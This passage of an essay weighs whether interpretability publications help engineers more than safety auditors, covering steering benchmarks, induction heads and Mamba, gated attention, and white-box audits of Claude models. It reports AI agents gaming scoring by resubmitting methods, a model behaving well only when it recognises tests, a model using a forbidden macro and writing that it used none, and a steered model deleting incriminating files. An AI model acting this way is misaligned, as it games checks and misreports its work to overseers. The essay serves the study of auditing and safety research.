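The simple difference-in-means method finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks, but for steering it was still far behind prompting the model in plain words. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did not improve. An engineer with a capable model would have little reason to steer it this way.

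Jørgensen and Hansen showed that the test had been somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. They chose features that were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a topic, such as "baseball", and they tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With these changes, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. However, the procedure needs labelled examples, and the main attraction of an autoencoder is that it doesn't need them. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable scientific point, but an engineer who needs a working product will still use prompting.

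The simple internal methods scored slightly higher than prompting at detecting concepts. The lead is too small to mean much by itself, especially since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the texts that contained each concept, and the wording often revealed the concept.

But the detection task in *AxBench* probably understates how useful a probe is to an auditor, because it covers only concepts that are present in the text, which another model can find by reading. Auditors have the most use for internal evidence when a model is concealing something and the text may contain no sign of it.

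### Repairing one model or improving many

*AxBench* also leaves out the use of interpretability in designing new models. Steering changes one existing model. A vector that makes one version of Gemma talk about bridges can't be used directly in a model with different activations, so each repair has to start again, at least in part. Understanding why a whole type of network fails could change how engineers build every later model. Orgad and colleagues see potential in both targeted fixes that avoid retraining and design choices based on an understanding of the computation. Their example of the second is Mamba, an architecture that drew on work about induction heads.

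Prompting competes with steering because both operate on an existing model, but no prompt can replace a better architecture. Engineers usually find better architectures by trial and error, and Orgad and colleagues think interpretability could reduce the trial and error by narrowing the range of designs worth trying. This is still mostly a hope, but because the alternatives differ, steering's poor results in *AxBench* are weak evidence about the value of design insights. A publisher can have little concern about the engineering value of another steering vector and still worry about a paper that explains why one architecture learns faster than another.

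The difference is less sharp for safety researchers. An audit concerns one model, and its findings may be out of date when the next version appears. An auditing method can carry over from model to model, and so can an explanation of how a training procedure produces deception. Such an explanation is also a design insight, and engineers would be interested in it if it also covered how the procedure produces skill.

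### How much engineers used interpretability before 2024

The fullest study of past influence is *From Insights to Actions*, by Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024). They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of those published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on natural language processing, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and annotated 556 papers by hand. Their subject was "interpretability and analysis", which includes studies of how models behave as well as studies of their internals.

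Of five subfields, respondents rated engineering for large language models as the least affected by interpretability and analysis research. For that subfield, 31% said the research was not important and 47% said it was somewhat important. In contrast, 63% said it was very important for work on reasoning, and 72% said so for work on bias. Most respondents agreed that the whole field would have progressed more slowly without this research, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than other respondents did.

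Citations also suggest that interpretability research has a real but limited influence on work outside the field. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most-cited outside papers, which were mostly about popular datasets, models and methods. Many cited interpretability work, but 28 were not "highly influenced" by any of it, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such papers acknowledge interpretability findings without being driven by them. That seems a little strong, because the other 22 were labeled highly influenced. The influence is clearer in less famous work. Of 456 outside papers that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods.

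Neither measure is a good estimate of n, the share of use that depended on publication. A citation may acknowledge a debt, supply background or satisfy a reviewer, and an engineer who uses a result inside a company may never publish anything that cites it. Survey answers record what people believe influenced them. The survey sample also represents industry poorly, since 41.3% of respondents were PhD students and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The citation network started from two conferences, so it could miss influential work at the large machine-learning conferences and on the blogs where much mechanistic interpretability work appears.

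The study makes it unlikely that the average interpretability paper of those years mattered much to people who built language models, but it is much less informative about the rare exceptions. It also doesn't show how useful the papers were to safety researchers, because none of the five subfields was alignment or auditing.

### What AI research agents change

Many of the barriers so far are shortages of human time and skill, such as when an engineer doesn't read the paper or can't spare a week to learn the software. AI agents that read papers, write code and run experiments can reduce these shortages for both groups, which raises a. They might also discover results independently, which lowers n. Whether such agents make publication matter more or less depends on which effect is larger.

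In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on safety work covering ten failures that have benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and send the model to a separate program for scoring. The program disqualified methods that significantly reduced general capability.

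The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents overtook the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, agents can try ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

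The agents also made heavy use of interpretability. Their jailbreak methods drew on published work about the refusal direction, and 24% of the 1,601 methods they proposed included steering. In the main run on sycophancy, 74% did. The winning method in that run steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the model to imitate the copy, which closed 26.4% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning and a simpler kind of self-imitation, their best method closed 18.7% of the gap. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to steering.

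In *AxBench*, steering did badly as a direct way to control a model, but here it was valuable as one step in a training method. Comparing finished techniques can miss uses like this. Agents can search through combinations that a human would not have the patience to try, and engineers' agents could run the same kind of search to raise scores on a capability benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also found that, among agents without internet access, those with a prepared survey of earlier research closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for those without one. This only suggests that access to the literature helps, because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than the difference between them.

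It is less clear how well agents can invent methods. By default, Chen and colleagues' agents stayed close to the published literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which built on an earlier paper. In two further runs, the researchers accepted a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The agents then found methods that the model rated as more novel than the human ideas, and that did at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual methods. In a broader test of behaviour, the novel method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

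If agents are better at exploiting known ideas than at finding new ones, publication matters more now than it did when only humans read papers. In that case, an agent can turn a published insight into dozens of experiments overnight, but probably would not have had the insight itself. Agents therefore raise the expected use of a result by both groups without much lowering the share of that use that depends on publication. This could change quickly. Once agents can reliably make the original discoveries, withholding one will achieve less, at least against companies that can afford to run many agents.

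The effect on the two groups also depends on feedback. In July 2026, a team centred at Princeton reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it had given agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of resources. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had suggested some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data, and they left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that does not explain the unspent budget.

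Engineering has more tasks with a clear score, and agents already do many of them. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although as recently as June their total effort was less than the humans'. They mostly implement, run and troubleshoot experiments, and rarely do high-level planning. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague instruction.

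Safety researchers can use agents in the same way when a failure has a benchmark, but much of alignment has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing alignment research with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, and that developers would then trust a model they should not. An agent's mistake will usually lower an engineer's score, but an auditor may get a report that shows no problems.

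Checking the work afterwards is often difficult too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Chen and colleagues monitored their agents and caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. They expect automation to benefit alignment more slowly than capabilities, because the harder failures may appear only after days of autonomous work.

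For now, agents probably help engineers more with a typical result, except where safety researchers have a good test. Publishers can influence this. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers could make a release favour defence by putting extra effort into defensive tools. With agents among the readers, a useful tool would be a set of models with planted hidden goals. An agent could test an auditing method on these models about as quickly as another agent can test a faster training method.

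## What engineers have built from interpretability results

Engineers have made limited use of interpretability results, and the best-documented exception is the induction head. Within a year of a detailed 2022 study of induction heads, engineers had used them to design a new architecture, and several later designs built on that architecture.

### The induction-head circuit

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all the tokens so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values.

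Suppose a text begins "Priya Nair met Tom and Priya". Two heads in different layers can together predict "Nair" as the next token:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The activations at "Nair" now contain the information that the previous token was "Priya".
2. At the second "Priya", the query of a head in a later layer matches keys that contain "previous token was Priya". "Nair" therefore gets most of the weight.
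3. The later head copies "Nair" into its output, which makes the model more likely to produce "Nair" next.

The later head is the induction head. The procedure works for names that never appeared together in the training data, because the heads don't rely on a stored table of common pairs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much this circuit contributes to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error on the 500th token and on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times.

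Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which the models gained most of their in-context learning ability. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads matched similar tokens as well as identical ones, so they suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but mostly correlations for large models.

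The team worked at Anthropic and gave safety as the reason for the research. They hoped reverse engineering models would help people fix safety problems systematically, and noted that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate after it has read a long text.

### How H3 used the circuit

Attention is expensive on long texts. Every token's query meets the key of every earlier token, so the work for N tokens grows roughly as N². A state-space model avoids this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, called the state:

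s_i = A s_{i−1} + B x_i

y_i = C s_i + D x_i

x_i is the input at token i, s_i is the state, y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. During training, the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can process a sequence of N tokens in about N log N steps. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the work for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for a state-space model. Ignoring constant factors, N² is about 100 times as large as N log N at 1,000 tokens and about 4,000 times as large at 65,000.

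In 2022, state-space models were still clearly worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and had to answer "2". The paper cites the argument by Olsson and colleagues that such abilities explain most in-context learning.

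The two existing state-space designs they tested, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked two abilities that attention has: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

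Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. In the example, the shift component delays the keys by one position, so the key for "a" multiplies the value of "2" when the model reaches "2". The diagonal component stores the product for the rest of the sequence. At the final "a", the query multiplies the stored information and passes "2" to the output.

The delay does much the same job as the earlier head in the induction circuit, and the final multiplication does roughly the job of the later one. Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less computation. They took the multiplications from it and described H3 as loosely inspired by it.

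They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
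| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

At about 125 million parameters, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers outperformed the transformer. Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for an existing transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

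The results are good evidence that H3 was a better state-space layer, but weaker evidence that the artificial tasks identified the right problem. GSS did worse than S4D on both tasks but had lower perplexity on real text. Once each design had two attention layers, H3's lead over GSS shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. An engineer could therefore have got nearly the same result by adding two attention layers to GSS, without knowing about induction heads.

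H3 alarmed some people in AI safety, and their concern was one of the reasons Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their 2023 post on publishing.

### Hyena, and what the tests had missed

Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, set out to replace attention completely. They cited the induction-head work as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can compute. They also added counting and arithmetic to the artificial tests, used longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and chose between versions of their design based on the results.

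Hyena combines long convolutions, which mix each token with earlier ones according to their distance, with gating, which multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input. A 355-million-parameter Hyena model matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training compute on texts of 2,000 tokens. The Hyena layer became faster than a highly optimised version of attention only somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast. Poli and colleagues found that the designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tests as on real text, which suggested that the tests could replace training runs that need much more compute.

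For *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that designs like H3 and Hyena still performed worse than attention. Leaving out pairs that were very common in the training data, tokens that completed a pair from earlier in the same text, such as a surname after a first name, made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap. A 70-million-parameter attention model predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

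H3 and Hyena were bad at recall even though they had passed earlier tests of it almost perfectly. Those tests asked for one item, at a fixed position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, whereas real text requires many recalls at unpredictable positions from a vocabulary of thousands. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test in which the model sees "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and must then give the numbers for A, C, F, E and B in a single pass. Attention solved it with 64 activations per token at every length they tried. The convolution designs exceeded 90% accuracy only when they had at least as many activations per token as the sequence had tokens.

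Adding three attention layers to a simple convolution model of about 350 million parameters lowered its perplexity to 8.59, compared with 9.44 for a similar transformer. The modified model used 18% less compute.

*Zoology* credits mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration, and its artificial experiments used two-layer models in the style of Olsson and colleagues. But its most important finding came from sorting a model's errors by type, which doesn't require looking at activations. Interpretability research had suggested that recall mattered, and ordinary error analysis then showed that the tests based on this idea were too easy.

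### Mamba

The state-space models before Mamba used the same matrices for every token, so a token's content could not affect how much of it entered the state. Gu and Dao (2023) changed this in *Mamba* by computing the matrices B and C and a step size Δ from the current token, a method they called selection. A large Δ clears the state and takes in the new token, while a small Δ keeps the state and ignores the token.

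Gu and Dao motivated Mamba's design with two artificial tasks: the induction-head task and selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler. Adding selection to a basic state-space model raised its accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. On the induction-head task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and then made no errors on sequences of more than a million. No other design worked beyond twice its training length, although memory limits kept Gu and Dao from testing attention beyond 16,384 tokens.

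Mamba also did well on real language. Its largest version, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on a set of standard benchmarks. Pythia, a family of open transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at that size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba generated text about five times as fast as a transformer, and its computation grew only in proportion to the length of the text.

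### Citation, inspiration and necessity

Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's selective updates. Nobody disputes that Gu and Dao cited the induction-head work. They may also have drawn on it when designing Mamba, or they may have needed it, meaning that without it they would have built Mamba later or not at all. Mamba counts towards n, the counterfactual share of use in the benefit formula, only if they needed the work.

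The four papers are fairly open about their sources:

| Paper | Drawn from interpretability | Drawn from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (H3) | The induction-head task and the argument that recall matters | Associative recall, linear attention, earlier state-space models |
| *Hyena Hierarchy* | Artificial tests and evidence that attention does more work than necessary | H3, gating, long convolutions |
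| *Zoology* | General inspiration and the two-layer test set-up | Decades of work on associative recall |
| *Mamba* | The induction-head task | Selective copying, gates in recurrent networks, the H3 layer, a gated form of attention |

Interpretability research clearly influenced H3 and Hyena. Orgad and colleagues are right that it also influenced Mamba, but "directly" makes it sound like the main source of the design. Gu and Dao credit "intuition" from two artificial tasks, induction heads and selective copying, and the second is a variant of an older memory test for recurrent networks. They chose the exact form of Mamba's selection mechanism because of its connection to the gates in those networks, and they prove that the gate is a special case of the mechanism.

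It is much harder to show that H3 needed interpretability research, because the associative recall test that guided its design would have existed without it. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to models of human memory from 1969 and to John Hopfield's 1982 networks, which he designed to retrieve stored patterns. Researchers tested neural Turing machines on a version of the task in 2014 and another kind of recurrent network in 2016. Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as their source for the task.

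The idea of selection also predates the 2022 induction-head paper. Gu and Dao mention a 2020 attempt at a special case in which Δ varied over time. Later designs kept the matrices fixed because varying them ruled out the fast convolution method, and larger states were impractical without it. Much of the work on Mamba went into a new algorithm that uses a graphics processor's fastest memory efficiently, which no study of attention heads would have provided.

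Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to take associative recall seriously. Designers could previously have seen this old toy problem as one benchmark among dozens, but the paper gave evidence that a closely related ability was behind much of what made transformers good at language. Although the evidence for large models was only correlational, engineers didn't need to wait for proof, because they could build a layer that passed the associative recall test and see whether perplexity fell.

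This probably gave the H3 team a head start, though nobody can say how long. The four papers came largely from one connected group that read the interpretability literature closely. Tri Dao co-wrote H3, Hyena and Mamba, and Christopher Ré co-wrote H3, Hyena and *Zoology*. The papers therefore shouldn't count as four independent cases, and they are weak evidence of how often engineers in general would use such a result.

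### Whether the gains lasted

In a 2023 online discussion of H3, one participant wrote that, as far as they knew, no work crediting interpretability had produced a real capability advance, especially one that persisted as models grew. They cited computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the argument that simple methods that benefit from scale eventually beat methods with human insight built in.

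The claim still holds for the original designs. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the models that use no attention, including Mamba and Hyena, had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and those two had shown long-context ability only on artificial tasks.

Hybrids have done much better. The same paper lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as models that keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that, as *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains, builds on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. Each layer keeps a memory matrix M, which it updates at every token:

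M_t = α_t M_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept and depends on the input, as in Mamba. The part in brackets erases some of what the memory held under the key k_t, and the last term writes the new value there. β_t sets the strength of both steps. Kimi Delta Attention, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, keeps this structure but lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026). The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) groups the H3 hybrid with later ones such as Jamba and Kimi Linear, because they all combine a few attention layers with layers that need less computation.

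These layers are essential to the models that use them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training, reports that removing the linear layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the same three-to-one mixture beat a full-attention transformer on eight of nine benchmarks, although the developers caution that the comparison doesn't show which component caused each gain.

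So the 2023 claim was premature. Some large, widely used open models now use designs that grew partly out of an interpretability result. It is harder to say whether the strongest closed models do too, because the companies behind them generally don't publish their architectures.

It is much less clear how much of the benefit came from interpretability. The rule for updating the memory comes from 1960 work on adaptive circuits, and later research on linear attention had already adopted it. Engineers found the three-to-one ratio by trying alternatives, and three teams reached it independently. A seven-to-one mixture was worse at recall, while a one-to-one mixture wasted memory. Poli and colleagues also cite work on GSS from earlier in 2022 that had already built hybrids by combining attention with layers that need less compute.

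Engineers also had a good alternative that didn't depend on H3 or Mamba. In the layers meant to save compute, some hybrids use sliding-window attention, which limits each token to attending to a fixed number of recent tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat a sliding-window hybrid on seven of the nine Qwen benchmarks, so the state-space research probably improved on what engineers would otherwise have built. This comparison is a better measure of publication's effect than the gain over a full-attention transformer, which overstates it.

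H3 was meant to improve recall in state-space models, but in hybrid models that ability seems to come mainly from attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the ordinary attention layers in these models retrieve information from earlier text, while the linear layers help build the queries that determine what the attention layers retrieve. Engineers mostly dealt with poor recall by keeping some attention.

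The practical effects of an interpretability result can take years to appear, so a recent result's effects so far may understate its eventual use. H3 appeared nine months after the induction-head paper, but only as a 125-million-parameter experiment and a few larger models that were still small by industry standards. Large hybrids became common only around 2025 and 2026. A safety researcher who looked in 2023 would have found several interesting papers and almost no practical effect.

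### Attention sinks and outlier activations

A second case began with the odd finding that many attention heads in large language models give a large share of their weight to a few tokens that carry little meaning, usually including the first one in the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The models also have outlier or "massive" activations, which are extremely large values in a few positions.

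The common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to be positive and sum to 1. The head can't give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so models learn to put the surplus weight on a token where it does little harm.

One possible remedy is a gate that can turn down a head's output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants. In the best one, the gate multiplies the output Y of each head:

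Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the layer's input, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

The gate reduced the average share of attention that the models gave to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. A version with only one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.79, while adding 400 million parameters to another part of the model lowered perplexity only to 5.96.

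The gate also let the models train at higher learning rates, including one at which training failed completely without it, and raised scores on a test of long texts by more than 10 points. Perplexity improved less in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, falling from 6.18 to 6.13.

These improvements are valuable for a change that slows the model by less than 2%, but they are weak evidence that the change came from studying sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) presents gated attention as a response to observations of sinks and outliers, but Qiu and colleagues give a different origin. They start from the long history of gates in neural networks and set out to measure the effect of gates in attention, which they say nobody had properly isolated. They knew the literature on sinks, but they report the disappearance of sinks as one of the gate's effects. They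 attribute the better performance to the gate adding a nonlinear step between two linear ones and setting much of the output close to zero depending on the current token.

Later summaries often make inventions seem to follow more directly from analysis than they did. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of sinks as motivating a series of changes to attention, but two of the papers it lists in that series are from 2023. The same tendency may explain why Orgad and colleagues claim a stronger influence of induction heads on Mamba than Gu and Dao do.

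Sinks may not have been hurting the models' performance, either. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that changes to a model's design can suppress sinks or massive activations separately without making the model worse at language. Models can therefore do without sinks, but this doesn't show that removing sinks improves them.

The gate reached a serious test faster than H3 did. Researchers had described attention sinks by 2023, and less than two years later a team at Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, was training models with the gate on trillions of tokens. A small change to attention is much easier to adopt than a new architecture, and the team could put the gate into Alibaba's next model. If a result suggests a small change like this, its publisher can expect engineers to find out quickly whether it works.

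### Potts's argument

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford's Christopher Potts uses both cases to defend interpretability against the charge that it doesn't improve models. He credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state-space models, including H3. He also says that sustained study of attention, including sinks and outlier values, has led to many fundamental improvements. He gives the further example of the register token, an extra position added to vision transformers that can absorb surplus attention.

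Potts also rejects the idea that the Bitter Lesson means such improvements must fail. He argues that insight from analysis doesn't have to produce a complicated, specialised system, and his example is position encodings, which transformers use to represent the order of tokens. Researchers studied why the early method failed on long texts and replaced it with more scalable ones, which helped make today's long inputs possible. The 2023 participant who appealed to the Bitter Lesson also named better position encodings as one of the few exceptions.

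Potts's list shows that analysis can improve models, and H3 alone would be enough to show it. The list is much less useful for estimating how often this happens, because he selected successes and didn't count the interpretability results that led nowhere. He also defines interpretability very broadly. He concedes that much of the work on attention may have been informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment, but he still counts it. By that standard, almost any engineer who investigates a failure is doing interpretability. The claim that interpretability drives progress then becomes hard to deny, but it is little help in deciding whether a safety team should publish a circuit.

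Potts is more pessimistic about safety. As of August 2025, he thought interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and he cited the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or any other mechanistic finding.

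Potts doesn't apply the same standard in these two judgements. He counts informal analysis as interpretability when it improves attention, but not when it finds the cause of sycophancy. Together, the judgements would weigh against publishing, because they show many benefits for engineers and almost none for safety researchers. Counting informal analysis in both cases would make the GPT-4o repair a success for safety, while excluding it would remove most of the work on attention sinks from the benefits to engineers, leaving induction heads as the main example.

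## What safety researchers and auditors have gained

Safety researchers have used interpretability more since Potts's pessimistic assessment in August 2025. Anthropic has examined the internals of several Claude models before releasing them, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have developed probes that screen conversations for misuse. As with H3 and Mamba, the value of interpretability here depends on what people could have done without it. For safety work, that means comparing white-box methods, which use a model's internals, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

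### Finding a planted fault

Researchers usually can't check the conclusions of an alignment audit, because nobody knows for certain what a model's goals are. In 2025, Anthropic avoided this problem by having one team give a model a hidden tendency to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, while other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

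Three of the four teams identified the fault. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. Access to the weights and data therefore seems to help a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much interpretability contributed, because a team with the training data may find the fault just by searching the text.

A later test removed this advantage. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), AI agents audited the same model. Agents with the new tool found the root cause more often than agents with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This is better evidence that white-box methods improve audits, but researchers had planted the fault, which may make it easier to find than one that develops by itself.

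The tool works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle step is ordinary text instead of a list of features. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a written description z, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the second copy. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the error term requires the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, and then limited how far the writing could drift.

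### Testing whether Claude behaves well only in tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. The main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Discarding those transcripts would not help if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had.

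Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare a version from early in the later stages of training with the final one. On several tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that they associated with evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from subtracting the activations on one sentence from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

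| Test | Model wrote that it was a test | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Steering along most directions either left the rate of harmful actions on the first test at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Steering along ten random features caused no harmful actions, so the effect depended on the direction chosen. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour compared with earlier models.

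I think this is a real gain for safety, because a black-box test can't easily show how a model would behave if it stopped recognising that it was being tested. The estimate is rough, though, because the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error and could not rule out that some steering directions represented good behaviour as well as evaluation awareness. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of its usual written reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning. In unsteered runs of the earlier version, the features only weakly predicted which responses would be harmful.

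The audit also found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had grown. Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out strategic deception, since the experiments were far from conclusive.

### What the 2026 audits added

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model began writing in it, which suggested that the model had inferred the user's "real" native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

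This is a good example of white-box work leading to a cause that people could check. It is also ordinary debugging, and an engineer with no interest in alignment would have valued it just as much.

Two other cases concerned honesty more directly:

- A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the final answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and noticed the mismatch, but had not planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing the computation supported this account.
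- Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after an instruction not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although nothing in the model's written output did.

The second case is the kind of evidence auditors most want from interpretability. But the descriptions also contain many false statements, sometimes including invented quotations or the names of people who do not appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means.

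Those reliability checks covered only claims about the text, where the right answer is known. Claims about what a model "believes" can't be checked that way, so the researchers tested whether their measure of evaluation awareness changed when it should. It was higher on tests than on real conversations, and it fell when they rewrote a test to be more realistic, even in transcripts where the model had written almost nothing about being tested.

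The comparisons are more informative than the totals because the researchers counted a transcript as aware if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, about 39% of transcripts with no awareness would still count as aware.

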